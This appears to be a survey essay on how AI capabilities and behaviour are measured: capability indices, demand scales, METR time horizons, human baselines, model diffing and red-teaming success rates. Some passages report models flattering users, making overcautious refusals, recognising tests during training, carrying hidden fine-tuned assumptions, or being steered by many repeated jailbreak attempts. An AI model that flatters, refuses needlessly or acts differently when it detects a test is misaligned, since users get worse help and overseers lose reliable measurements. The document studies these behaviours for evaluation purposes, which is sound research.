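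These weaknesses matter less when a conclusion depends only on the direction of a difference. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of AI evaluations in academic papers, used the ECI to measure how far the tested models were behind the best ones. Two main results kept the same sign when the researchers switched to Arena ratings or to an index from the company Artificial Analysis that covered only 55% of the papers. We would expect this if the three scales mostly agree about order, so it is not evidence that their units are equal.

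Epoch also connects the index to absolute results. Its website shows a fitted curve for each benchmark, so a reader can look up the score to expect from a model with a given ECI. An ECI of 150, for example, corresponds to about 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML. These scores are predictions rather than test results, and they are only as informative as the benchmarks. But a reader can check them, and moving the anchors wouldn't change the scores predicted for a model.

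### Gaps in months

Evaluators can also express a gap in capability as time, for example as the number of months by which open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones. One way to calculate this is to divide the gap by the rate of progress. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other. At 0.55 units a year, that equals a little over four months of progress. This calculation assumes that the scale has equal intervals, so Lewis's objections apply in full.

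Another way is to look up when a leading model first reached the follower's score. Epoch's list of record-holders includes these entries:

| Model | Release date | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |

Suppose an open-weight model came out on 17 June 2025 with a score of 143. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach that score, so the lag is two and a half months. The lag depends only on release dates and the order of the scores, so rescaling the index wouldn't change it as long as the order stayed the same. Measuring the lag in months therefore avoids the problem of unequal intervals, and months have a true zero and are a unit everyone understands.

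A lag measured in units of time can change abruptly with a small change in score. If the open-weight model had scored 142.5 instead of 143, o1 would have been the first to reach its level, and the lag would have been six months, more than twice as long. That half-point difference is well within the error of the estimates. However, any score from 142.7 to 144.6 gives practically the same lag.

The lag also depends on the tests. The same model can be four months behind on general benchmarks and seven months behind on hacking tasks. Epoch mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks. If they do, the true gap is larger than the one the index measures.

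A lag depends on the leaders' pace as much as on the follower's ability. Suppose an open-weight model has just reached the level that the leaders reached four months ago. If no one releases anything for a year, the lag will grow to sixteen months, even though the gap in capability hasn't changed.

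## Scales anchored to task demands or to human performance

The Epoch index calculates each benchmark's difficulty together with each model's capability, so adding a new model can shift both. In high jumping, by contrast, officials measure the height of the bar before anyone jumps, and whether an athlete clears 2 metres doesn't depend on who else competes. Several research groups have similarly tried to fix how demanding a test item is before they look at how any AI system did on it. They have no direct way to measure demands, though, and every substitute they have found involves people in some way.

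### Rating what an item demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". It uses 18 rubrics, each describing one kind of demand that an item can make. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people believe, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two, volume and atypicality, cover features that can make an item harder without requiring more of any ability.

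Every rubric runs from level 0 (no demand) to level 5+, with a description of each level and three example items. The same task can be at different levels on different rubrics. In one puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the reader has to say where Sally will look. This puzzle might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and at level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

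Volume matters because benchmark designers can make an item harder just by adding more to it. If an item consists of ten simple additions and all ten must be right, a system that gets each sum right 95% of the time will pass only about 60% of the time, although the item requires no more arithmetic skill than a single sum. Atypicality rates how unlikely it is that an item has appeared in textbooks or on the internet, where a model could have memorised it. A nineteenth number, which isn't a demand, records the chance that a guess would be wrong.

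Zhou and colleagues then collected 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 published benchmarks and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate each item on all 18 rubrics, which produced 289,944 ratings. The ratings are informative even before anyone tests a system. For example, they show that a set of civil service exam questions meant to measure logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on most of the other scales, so a low score on it could have many causes.

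To check the ratings, five of the researchers rated 50 items for each rubric, with three people rating each item. Their agreement averaged 0.83 on an index that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when their ratings are as scattered as random ones. On a six-level scale, that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.7 levels between raters. After they had settled their differences, the agreed levels matched GPT-4o's with an average of 0.86, and at worst 0.75. (The paper describes this last comparison as the same index in one place and as a rank correlation in another.)

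The raters were all authors of the paper, and I would expect outsiders working from the rubrics alone to agree somewhat less.

Zhou and colleagues also point out that the levels have no ground truth to check them against, so agreement is only evidence that readers understand the rubrics the same way.

### From success rates to an ability

To measure one ability of one system, Zhou and colleagues go through four steps:

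1. They pick a scale, such as knowledge of the natural sciences.
2. For each level of that scale, they keep only the items on which no other demand is higher than that level.
3. They calculate the share of these items that the system got right at each level.
4. They fit an S-shaped curve to the shares and read off the level at which it crosses 50%.

The natural-science curve for Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, crosses 50% at level 4.3, so the model's ability on this scale is 4.3. It solves about half of the items at that level, a larger share of easier items and a smaller share of harder ones.

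They give the example of a system with four abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) that meets an item with demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The item demands level 4 on the second scale, where the system's ability is only 2, so we can predict that the system will probably fail and explain why. Comparing averages would suggest that it would succeed, since its abilities average 2.25 and the item's demands average only 1.25.

Zhou and colleagues call the scale "absolute rather than relative" and support the claim with a thought experiment. Llama got 62% of the selected natural-science items right. Adding 500 copies of each of the 699 items at level 5 would lower Llama's average to below 40%, but would not change its success rate at each level or its ability of 4.3. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which builds on Zhou and colleagues' items, also uses the term "absolute demand scales".

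Llama would also stay at 4.3 without the results of the other 14 models tested, because its curve is fitted to its own results alone. This is an advantage over a rating or the Epoch index.

The measured ability, however, depends more on the items. Suppose the system with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) takes items with demands (0, 4, 4, 0). These items count towards level 4 on the third scale, since no other demand exceeds 4, but the system will fail most of them because its second ability is only 2. If the battery contains many such items, the system's measured third ability will be below 4. Copying existing items does not distort the measurement, but adding a different mix of items at the same level can.

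Abilities near the top of the scale also depend heavily on how the curve is fitted. The battery has few items at level 5 or above, and the best models still solve a good share of these items. To make the curve come down, the researchers add an artificial point at level 20 with a success rate of zero and give it half of the total weight, so any ability above 5 depends partly on that choice.

### Predicting results on new tasks

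If the levels describe something real about items, they should help predict which items a system will get right. For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a predictor that used only an item's 18 demand levels and its guessing number. They compared it with two predictors that used the text of the question, one a language model fine-tuned for the task and the other based on word embeddings, which represent the meanings of words as lists of numbers.

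The table gives the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, averaged over the models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Items from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

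On familiar tasks, predictions based on 19 numbers are as good as those of a fine-tuned language model that reads the whole question. On new benchmarks they are better, and their predicted probabilities differ from the actual success rates by an average of 4 percentage points, compared with 12 for the language model. The predictions get worse for the strongest models, though. For OpenAI's o1, the figure falls from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. The researchers think predictions get worse on new material mainly because their items don't cover enough combinations of demands, and very hard items are especially scarce.

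These results are good evidence that the levels are in roughly the right order, but they can't show that the spacing between levels is right. The predictor is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that split cases by criteria such as whether the demand for logical reasoning is above 3. If someone relabelled levels 1 to 5 as 1, 10, 50, 51 and 1,000, the trees could make the same splits with different cut-offs and produce the same predictions.

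### People in the rubrics

The rubrics describe tasks, but Zhou and colleagues chose the levels with people in mind. For the knowledge scales, they started from five stages of education, from elementary school to graduate study. In statistics on how many people reach each stage, they noticed that roughly one person in 10^(l − 1) could solve a question at level l, and they adopted this as a rule of thumb for all the scales.

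The levels therefore originate in a norm, but not every claim that uses them is norm-referenced. A pass mark taken from a norm stops being norm-referenced once somebody fixes it, and the same is true of levels fixed by a written rubric. If everyone learned calculus tomorrow, a calculus question would still fit the same description in the rubric and keep its level. The claim "This system has an ability of 4.3 in natural science" is therefore criterion-referenced.

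Saying that a system is better at science than at logic compares a level on one scale with a level on another. The descriptions of the two scales don't make a 4 in science equal to a 4 in logic. The rule about how many people succeed is supposed to do that, so comparisons between scales still depend on the human population.

Zhou and colleagues go further and call the scales ratio scales, on which level 6 is twice as demanding as level 3. If everyone succeeded at level 0 and each further level cut the share of people who succeed tenfold, doubling a level would square that share. One in 100 people would solve an item at level 2, and one in 10,000 an item at level 4. "Twice as demanding" would then have a definite, though unusual, meaning. But they also say that doubling the level halves the log-odds of success, which doesn't fit the logistic curve they use. For a system with an ability of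 4, the log-odds on that curve at levels 1, 2 and 4 are in the proportion 3 to 2 to 0.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) are more careful in the supplement to the later version, published in *Nature* under the same title. They describe capabilities as "relative to a pre-defined demand" and all taxonomies of abilities as "culture-laden". Measuring capabilities relative to a demand fixed in advance is no worse than measuring a table's length relative to the metre. Whether the levels on these particular scales are in the right places is a harder question.

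### Levels as shares of the world's population

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tried to check the marks against data on people. They define an item's level by the share p of the world's population that would get it right:

L = −log_B(p).

The base B determines how much rarer success becomes with each level. If 3% of people can solve an item, it is at level 1.5 with base 10 and 2.5 with base 4. An item that everyone can solve is at level 0 with any base.

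Changing the base of the logarithm only changes the unit, but moving the zero also changes the ratios between levels. The earlier rule of thumb, as Romero and colleagues write it, adds half a level to every item, and they use that version in part of their own analysis. Items that 10% and 1% of people can solve are at levels 1 and 2 without the added half level, and at levels 1.5 and 2.5 with it. The harder item is twice as demanding only without the addition, so anyone using such ratios has to choose one formula.

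Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so the researchers started with items and results from five sources: the international school assessments PISA and TIMSS, a public-domain reasoning test called ICAR, a two-minute reasoning test from the medical database UK Biobank, and a set of 401 items compiled to study the reliability of language models. They then gave language models an item, a description of the people who took it and their success rate, and asked the models to estimate the rate for the whole world. The prompt told them to allow for factors such as age, access to schooling, forgetting, health and language.

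To test this step, they asked the language models to estimate the success rate of everyone who had taken a test from that of one subgroup, such as younger people, and compared the estimates with the known rates. On ICAR, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 points for assuming that everyone did as well as the subgroup. On TIMSS, they were off by 12 to 16 points, and their correlation with the true rates was only about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the unadjusted subgroup rates. The adjustment therefore seems to have lost information on TIMSS.

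This test was also easier than estimating results for the world's population, because each subgroup was part of the group whose results the models had to estimate, whereas most of humanity has never taken any of these tests. Romero and colleagues see the weaker TIMSS results as a challenge that better models may overcome. They may be right, but nobody can check an estimate for the whole world until somebody tests a much broader sample.

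Errors in the estimated share of people who succeed change the level most for hard items. Overestimating the share by 12 percentage points lowers the base-10 level from 0.30 to 0.21 when the true share is 50%, but from 1.5 to 0.8 when it is 3%. For an item at level 5, which one person in 100,000 can solve, a study of 1,000 people would most likely find nobody who could solve it.

The researchers then compared the estimated shares with the levels that the ADeLe rubrics assign, and fitted a base for each group of scales. If the rubrics had worked as intended, every base would have been 10, and one person in 10,000 would succeed at level 4. The last column below applies the formula to the fitted bases:

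| Scale | Fitted base | Share who succeed at level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | about 32 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Attention | about 17 | 1 in 84,000 |
| Metacognition | about 6.7 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Knowledge | about 5.1 | 1 in 680 |
| Comprehension and expression | about 1 | nearly everyone |

If these figures are roughly right, a 4 for volume is far from equivalent to a 4 for knowledge, and a chart that shows a system's uncalibrated abilities side by side is misleading. A base of about 1 is a more fundamental problem, because it means people did about equally well on items at every level. For understanding other minds, higher-level items even appeared easier, probably because there were so few of them.

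Romero and colleagues admit that measuring people and machines on a scale made from people may look circular, but reply that we could measure feet using the average human foot as the unit. Such a unit works, as horsepower does, provided that somebody fixes it once. They define the share by "today's world population". If later researchers recalculate it every decade, better schooling will lower the level of many items, and an unchanged AI system will appear to get worse.

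### Task length as a scale

One of the ADeLe scales, volume, is based on the logarithm of the time a competent person needs for a task. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures tasks only by how long they take people. A system's *time horizon* is the task length at which it has a 50% success rate. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

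The formula closely resembles the one behind the Epoch index:

P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t)).

Here t is the time people need for the task, h is the system's horizon, α is the slope and σ is again the logistic curve. A system with a horizon of 2 hours and a slope of 0.7 for each doubling of task length will complete 50% of two-hour tasks, 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. Its success rate reaches 80% only on tasks of half an hour or less.

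Because the times people take on the tasks are known in advance, METR can calculate a system's time horizon without reference to other systems. The horizon has a familiar unit and a true zero. Romero and colleagues consider it a more meaningful way to compare AI systems with people than a benchmark average, although they note that the human sample is very specific.

The people whose times METR uses are called baseliners. Suppose all of them had been twice as slow. Every t would double, and doubling every h would fit the results exactly as well, because

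log 2h − log 2t = log h − log t.

If system X had a horizon of 1 hour and system Y, released eight months later, had one of 4 hours, then with human baseliners who took twice as long on every task, their horizons would be 2 and 8 hours. The ratio would still be 4 and the doubling time would still be four months, but claims about a fixed length would change. Someone who expects a big change when horizons reach a month of work would now expect it one doubling time, or four months, earlier.

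The ratios hold only if the error is uniform. If the baseliners on short tasks were typical and only those on long tasks were twice as slow, X's horizon would be 1 hour and Y's about 8 hours. The horizon would have doubled three times in eight months instead of twice, and the doubling time would shrink from 4 months to 2.7. Long tasks are also the most expensive to time. Having five people each do a 40-hour task takes five working weeks of labor, even if none of them gives up.

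People can take very different amounts of time on the same task. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis reports that METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than baseliners at maintenance tasks from METR's code, so a task that took a baseliner ten hours would take an engineer about one. METR recruits baseliners by convenience, so their ability may also have varied considerably from task to task. The baseliners' own horizon was only about an hour and a half, so an AI system with a horizon of 15 hours isn't necessarily ten times as good as an engineer.

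A horizon also depends on the shape of the curve. Changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowered its horizon by about 25%, a strange result for a measure of ability. This happens because failures on easy tasks flatten the curve and stretch it towards longer tasks. Without them, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. Lewis suggests that the short and long tasks come from sets with different slopes, which a single curve can't fit well.

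### Linear ability and exponential horizons

Horizons have grown exponentially, and people often cite this as evidence that AI itself is improving exponentially. Lewis argues that steady progress in ability would produce the same graph. Research on how long people take over test questions suggests that the time rises exponentially with the difficulty of the question relative to the person's ability:

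time = 10^(difficulty − ability).

If the difficulty of the tasks an AI system can handle rises by the same amount each year, the time people need for those tasks is multiplied by the same factor each year. The horizon therefore grows exponentially while difficulty grows linearly. The formula also explains why using slower baseliners would multiply every horizon by a constant, since lowering their ability has the same effect on every task.

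METR's data fit this account. The share of METR's tasks that a model completes rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of its horizon, and each extra 6 percentage points correspond to about one doubling of the horizon. If Alice completes 70% of the tasks and Bob 50%, her horizon is about ten times as long as his, but few people would call her ten times as good an engineer.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the step between them would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which is an odd conclusion. On the 80% horizon, the same step was only about 40% as large as everything before it. But any quantity that keeps doubling gains more in each doubling time than it gained in all its earlier history.

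A defender can answer that time is the right measure because employers pay for labour by the hour, and a system that can do tasks twice as long may be twice as useful. Lewis accepts that the choice is partly a matter of taste, but he doubts that usefulness follows the horizon closely, because horizons rose from about one hour to about five while METR's studies of programmers found effects ranging from 20% slower to 20% faster work. It can be true that the horizon doubled in task length, but concluding that the system became twice as capable requires an assumption beyond the data.

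He also questions the apparent acceleration of horizons in 2024. It began around when models had mastered the shortest tasks, which are single steps in software work, and moved on to tasks with many steps. As with the ten additions, a small improvement on each step greatly improves the success rate on the whole task. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 35% of ten-step tasks, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 60%. The Epoch index also accelerated around then, but if both changes come from a switch to tests with steeper slopes, they don't confirm each other.

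### Choosing the people

Most comparisons with people are much simpler than these scales. An evaluator gives some people the same benchmark, averages their scores and calls the result "human level". On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, experts in the relevant fields average about 70%, and Romero and colleagues report that leading models score 85% to 88%. These models score above the average expert. They would be much further above a random sample of adults, and might be below the best expert in each field.

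A review by Wei and colleagues (2025) found that human baselines often rest on small or convenience samples, that people and models don't always get the same items, and that evaluators fail to report the uncertainty in the baselines. This uncertainty can be large enough to affect a comparison. If 20 experts average 70% on a test, with a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 63% to 77%, so a model that scores 74% hasn't been shown to beat the average expert.

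A human baseline also applies only to the items people were tested on. If developers replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one, someone has to test people again. This is the main practical argument for scales like those of Romero and colleagues, which would let evaluators compare a system with people on items that no person has taken.

Such scales assume that what is hard for people is hard for machines. There is evidence for this on simple tasks such as addition and anagrams, where both people and language models fail more often as the difficulty rises. But Lewis thinks the general abilities of people and language models don't correspond well, and that this is why AI seems so uneven to us. If a system fails easy items on a scale and solves hard ones, its success rate won't fall steadily as difficulty rises, and the point where a fitted curve crosses 50% will mean very little.

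### Above the best people

Human-anchored scales can't measure difficulty beyond human ability. With a base of 10, an item that only one living person could solve is at about level 9.9, and an item that nobody could solve has no level. Similarly, a task that nobody can finish has no human completion time. Ordinary benchmarks are also limited by human ability, because someone has to write the answer key.

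Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* uses chess to explain the problem. In 1970, evaluators could have asked grandmasters to grade a program's moves, and for decades the grades would have matched the program's strength fairly well. By the late 1990s this would have stopped working, because the moves grandmasters prefer don't always win. Chess programmers avoided this human limit by returning to comparative results: they had programs play each other and ranked them.

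In some fields, people can check an answer that they couldn't have found, such as a proof of an open problem in mathematics. Checking the proof establishes an absolute result, that the system solved the problem. The failure of earlier mathematicians to solve it is evidence that the result is above human level. Existing exams can't distinguish a system that is slightly better than the best people from one that is vastly better, because both will get 100%.

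In other fields, a better system can get a lower score when human judgments are the standard. Manheim imagines an AI system that detects cancers on scans where no doctor can see them. Suppose doctors mark 50 cancers in a set of scans, and the system reports those 50 and 10 real ones that the doctors could not see. Measured against the doctors' labels, 10 of the system's 60 reports would count as false alarms, while a system that copied the doctors would get a perfect score.

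Later outcomes could correct the mistake, since some of those 10 patients will develop cancers that doctors can diagnose a year later, but somebody would have to go back and check, which Manheim considers unlikely. Treatment recommendations are even harder to check. If a system recommends a drug that doctors believe is wrong for the patient, they will normally refuse to prescribe it, leaving no outcome to measure.

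## Comparative descriptions of how systems behave

Tests and scales measure what an evaluator has already decided to look for. When a company updates its chatbot, the new version may flatter users more, hedge less or give worse financial advice, and perhaps nobody thought to test for the change that matters.

Researchers often describe how systems behave by comparing them. They give two or more systems the same inputs, describe in words each difference they find between the outputs, and check whether the description holds on new inputs. A *judge*, usually a language model with written instructions, does the checking. The method produces comparative claims such as "A is friendlier than B", which do not establish how friendly either system is.

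### Differences between outputs

Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, automated this procedure for pairs of language models. They call any axis along which two texts can differ, such as formal to friendly, a "vibe", and they find vibes in four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads a small sample of prompts with both models' answers and proposes axes.
2. Two other language models judge further pairs of answers. They give 1 if model A is higher on the axis, −1 if it is lower and 0 if there is no difference. Each judge sees every pair twice, in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as 0.
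3. The researchers drop an axis if the two judges agree too little or if its average score is too close to zero.
4. A simple classifier uses the remaining scores to guess which model wrote which answer. GPT-4o then looks for new axes in the pairs that the classifier got wrong.

If A's answer is friendlier on 40 prompts out of 100, B's is friendlier on 10, and neither is friendlier on the other 50, the average friendliness score is 0.3. The score would be the same whether both models were warm or both were cold.

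Dunlap and colleagues used votes from Chatbot Arena to compare Llama-3-70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Llama was friendlier and funnier, used more formatting and commented less on ethics. The axes of difference discovered in the study identified the right model about 80% of the time on new conversations, compared with 72% for a ready-made list of ten common axes. The discovered axes were no better at predicting which answer people preferred, which both sets did only about 61% of the time.

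A difference between models can be reliable but rare, so *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) reports two numbers for each description, based on 500 new prompts. *Frequency* is the share of prompts on which the judge sees the described difference in either direction, and *accuracy* is the share of those on which it runs in the predicted direction. In one test case, a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the description "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful" had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4% (17 of the 500 prompts).

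A single combined score would hide both how often a behaviour appears and how consistently it is stronger in one system. If a behaviour appears on 10% of prompts and always comes from A, A leads by 10 percentage points. A also leads by 10 points if the behaviour appears on every prompt and is stronger in A 55% of the time. When the behaviour appears, the description "A shows more of this than B" is always right in the first case but right only slightly more often than chance in the second.

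*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) compares a model with a modified version of itself. One language model reads about 20 pairs of answers on a theme and describes how the versions differ. Another then reads the description and a single new answer, without being told which version wrote it, and scores which version the answer fits better. If the researchers test enough descriptions, some will pass by chance, so they apply a statistical correction meant to ensure that, on average, at most 5% of the descriptions that pass are false.

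In one case, researchers edited ten facts in a Llama model, including one about Tirana, the capital of Albania. The edited model began bringing up the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union in response to unrelated prompts, and it often described entertainers as political figures. A conventional yes-or-no questionnaire had shown almost no change.

Their results also depended heavily on the prompts. They examined a model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. On prompts about personality and values, none of 135 descriptions passed the test. On prompts that asked for facts about people and other subjects, an average of 10 out of 50 did, mostly because the modified model gave vaguer or less accurate answers. A finding of no difference between two models is therefore specific to the prompts used.

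The choice of comparator also affects which traits are reported. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists traits that distinguish Grok-4's answers and names another model beside each one. One trait, a conversational and sometimes informal tone, is listed with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It might not have been listed if Grok-4 had been compared with a more conversational model.

### Prompts on which models disagree

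Most everyday prompts reveal little about a model's character, because any competent model answers them in much the same way. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for prompts on which models differ. They drew random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve the company's IT costs.

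Twelve models answered more than 300,000 such requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a range of possible responses, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and matched each model's answer to a point on this range. The disagreement score is the standard deviation of the twelve models' scores on whichever of the two values divides them more. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

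Zhang and colleagues mainly wanted to find faults in *model specifications*, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. Five of the twelve models came from OpenAI, which had published a detailed specification. Three language models judged by majority vote whether the answers complied with it. All five OpenAI models failed to comply on 9.7% of the requests that produced the most disagreement, but on only 0.7% of those that produced the least. Disagreement is therefore a useful guide to where a specification contradicts itself or leaves too much open.

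A comparison that uses only requests two models treat differently is a poor guide to how different the models are in ordinary use. For example, models A and B might treat 9,900 of 10,000 requests identically, both refusing 300 of those. On the remaining 100, A refuses 80 and B refuses 20. An evaluator who looks only at those 100 will report refusal rates of 80% and 20%, but over all 10,000 the rates are 3.8% and 3.2%.

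The researchers also counted *outliers*, answers that differed by at least 4 points from those of at least 9 of the other 11 models. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the most. This count depends on how many models from the same family are in the pool. If all five Claude models gave the same unusual answer, each would differ from at most seven others, so none of their answers would count as an outlier. Grok 4 was the only model from its family, so the same answer from Grok alone would have counted. An outlier isn't necessarily a fault. Some of Grok's were clear misbehaviour, such as telling an undecided voter whom to vote for, while some of Claude's were overcautious refusals.

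### Differences inside the models

Two models can also differ in ways that don't show in their outputs. Kempf and colleagues tested a model from an earlier study that had been fine-tuned to assume, without stating it, that its user is a woman. Neither of the two methods they tried detected this, because the assumption never appeared in the model's answers to their prompts. They found only side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter and less detailed answers. Kempf and colleagues think someone with access to the model's internals could plausibly have found the assumption.

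*Model diffing*, in its original sense, means comparing models' internals. Researchers record each model's *activations*, the numbers that a network computes on the way from input to output. A tool called a *crosscoder* then breaks the activations of both models down into a common list of *features*, which are patterns that often correspond to something a person can name. Every feature has one vector for model A and one for model B, and their lengths, a and b, indicate how much the feature contributes to each model's activations. The ratio

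a/(a + b)

is close to 1 for a feature that only A uses, close to 0 for one that only B uses, and close to 0.5 for a shared feature.

The two models are usually a base model and a fine-tuned version of it. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) says such comparisons have revealed mechanisms behind "emergent misalignment", in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model misbehave much more broadly. Anthropic used model diffing in its report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to follow how the model came to recognise tests during training. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning mainly adjusts mechanisms the base model already has, and argues that existing crosscoders aren't sensitive enough to detect such small changes.

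Jiralerspong and Bricken extended the method to models with different architectures. Ordinary crosscoders favour shared features, because their training rewards features that help reconstruct both models, so they reserved part of the feature list for each model's exclusive use. When they compared Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B, one of the Qwen features concerned alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and one of the Llama features concerned American exceptionalism. Strengthening the Llama feature made the model assert American superiority, which is good evidence that the feature affects behaviour.

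Reserving a feature for one model doesn't prove that the other model lacks it. On artificial data with known answers, the new method found more of the truly exclusive features than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it usually produced more false positives too. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade for safety work, where missing a feature is worse than checking one too many. Correctly identifying a feature still doesn't show how often the related behavior occurs, so an evaluator would have to measure how often Llama produces boasts about America without any tampering.

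### Traits that all the systems share

Jiralerspong and Bricken liken model diffing to software that shows programmers which lines of code have changed between two versions. Model diffing misses problems that both models share, just as a bug in both versions of the code won't appear among the changes.

Suppose models A and B each flatter the user in 30% of conversations. A judge who compares them will find A more flattering about as often as B, so the average score will be near zero, and a procedure like VibeCheck will drop flattery as an axis. If the evaluator instead compares A with model C, which flatters in 5% of conversations, flattery may well become A's most prominent trait.

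Zhang and colleagues found that all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The judges decided that this broke the specification, under which models should present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. The refusal is defensible, though, because the specification also calls for factual accuracy. A search for disagreement among these models would have missed this shared refusal, but the researchers caught it because they also checked answers against a fixed document.

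Joint failures on low-disagreement requests could make up a large share of the total even if each is unlikely. If 1,000 of 10,000 requests had high disagreement and the rest had low disagreement, the failure rates of 9.7% and 0.7% would produce 97 joint failures on the high-disagreement requests and 63 on the others. Someone who examined only the high-disagreement requests would miss about two fifths of the joint failures.

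The model that looks for differences can have blind spots. Dunlap and colleagues compared VibeCheck's findings with an earlier study in which 200 people described how ChatGPT's answers differ from human ones. VibeCheck found most of the same differences, but missed that ChatGPT may make up facts. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o, which proposed the axes, was bad at noticing a weakness of GPT models.

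Reporting a rate for each model shows the traits that models share. Developers can do this in a *system card*, the report that accompanies a new model, by listing how often the new model and earlier ones misbehaved in a set of test scenarios. If the new model and its predecessor both flatter users in 30% of the scenarios, the card will list 30% for each, whereas a list of differences would omit flattery. Each figure is an absolute claim about one model in those scenarios, and readers can subtract one from the other to compare the models.

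Subtracting one model's rate from another's is only fair if both models were tested on the same scenarios and scored by the same judge. If the developer has made the scenarios harder since the last release but copies the predecessor's figure from the old system card, a rise from 4% to 6% may be due entirely to the new scenarios.

### From a difference to a claim about safety

People who see two models' misbehaviour rates usually want to conclude that one model is safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines that conclusion for *red teaming*, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. A common measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that, according to a judge, the testers got the system to fulfil.

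They introduce the problem with a medical trial. After three years, 65% of the patients who received a new treatment are alive, compared with 40% of those who received the standard one. This is a *descriptive* claim about these patients, and it is beyond dispute. The claim that the new treatment would also keep more patients alive in the wider population is *inferential*, and it depends on who was in the trial and how many patients there were. "The new treatment is superior" is an *evaluative* claim. It requires the inference to be right and three-year survival to be a good measure of superiority, which it might not be if the side effects are terrible.

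Red teaming involves the same steps. Testers may have succeeded on 40 of 100 requests with system A and 65 with system B. From this they may infer that B is more likely to comply with requests of this kind under these conditions, and then conclude that A is safer. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the rates can be meaningfully compared if two conditions hold:

- *Conceptual coherence*: the two estimands, the underlying quantities that the rates estimate, are worth comparing. Two-year survival with one treatment and three-year survival with another are not, however many patients took part.
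- *Measurement validity*: the rates accurately measure those estimands.

### One attempt or fifty

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published study that reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two red-teaming methods on the same model. The 31% came from one response per request. For the method with the 89% rate, the testers generated 392 responses per request and counted the request as a success if the most promising response succeeded. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

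Counting attempts differently can also mislead people who compare systems. If a system fails with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

For a system that fails 2% of the time, the chance of at least one failure in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. If an evaluator reports this figure beside the single-attempt rate of a system that fails 5% of the time, the better system will look far worse:

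| | One attempt | At least one failure in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 2% | 64% |
| System B | 5% | 92% |

A is better than B in both columns. B comes out ahead only when its result in one column is compared with A's result in the other. The left column is more relevant to a user who asks once, and the right column to someone who can keep trying until the system complies, so neither is the correct one in general.

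The right column assumes that every request has the same chance of failure. Suppose instead that B always fails on 5% of requests and never fails on the others. Repeating a request then changes nothing, so B's failure rate is 5% after one attempt and still 5% after fifty. If A has a 2% chance of failing on each attempt at any request, A is better for a user who asks once and much worse for one who repeats the request many times. A claim that A is safer should therefore specify the number of attempts.

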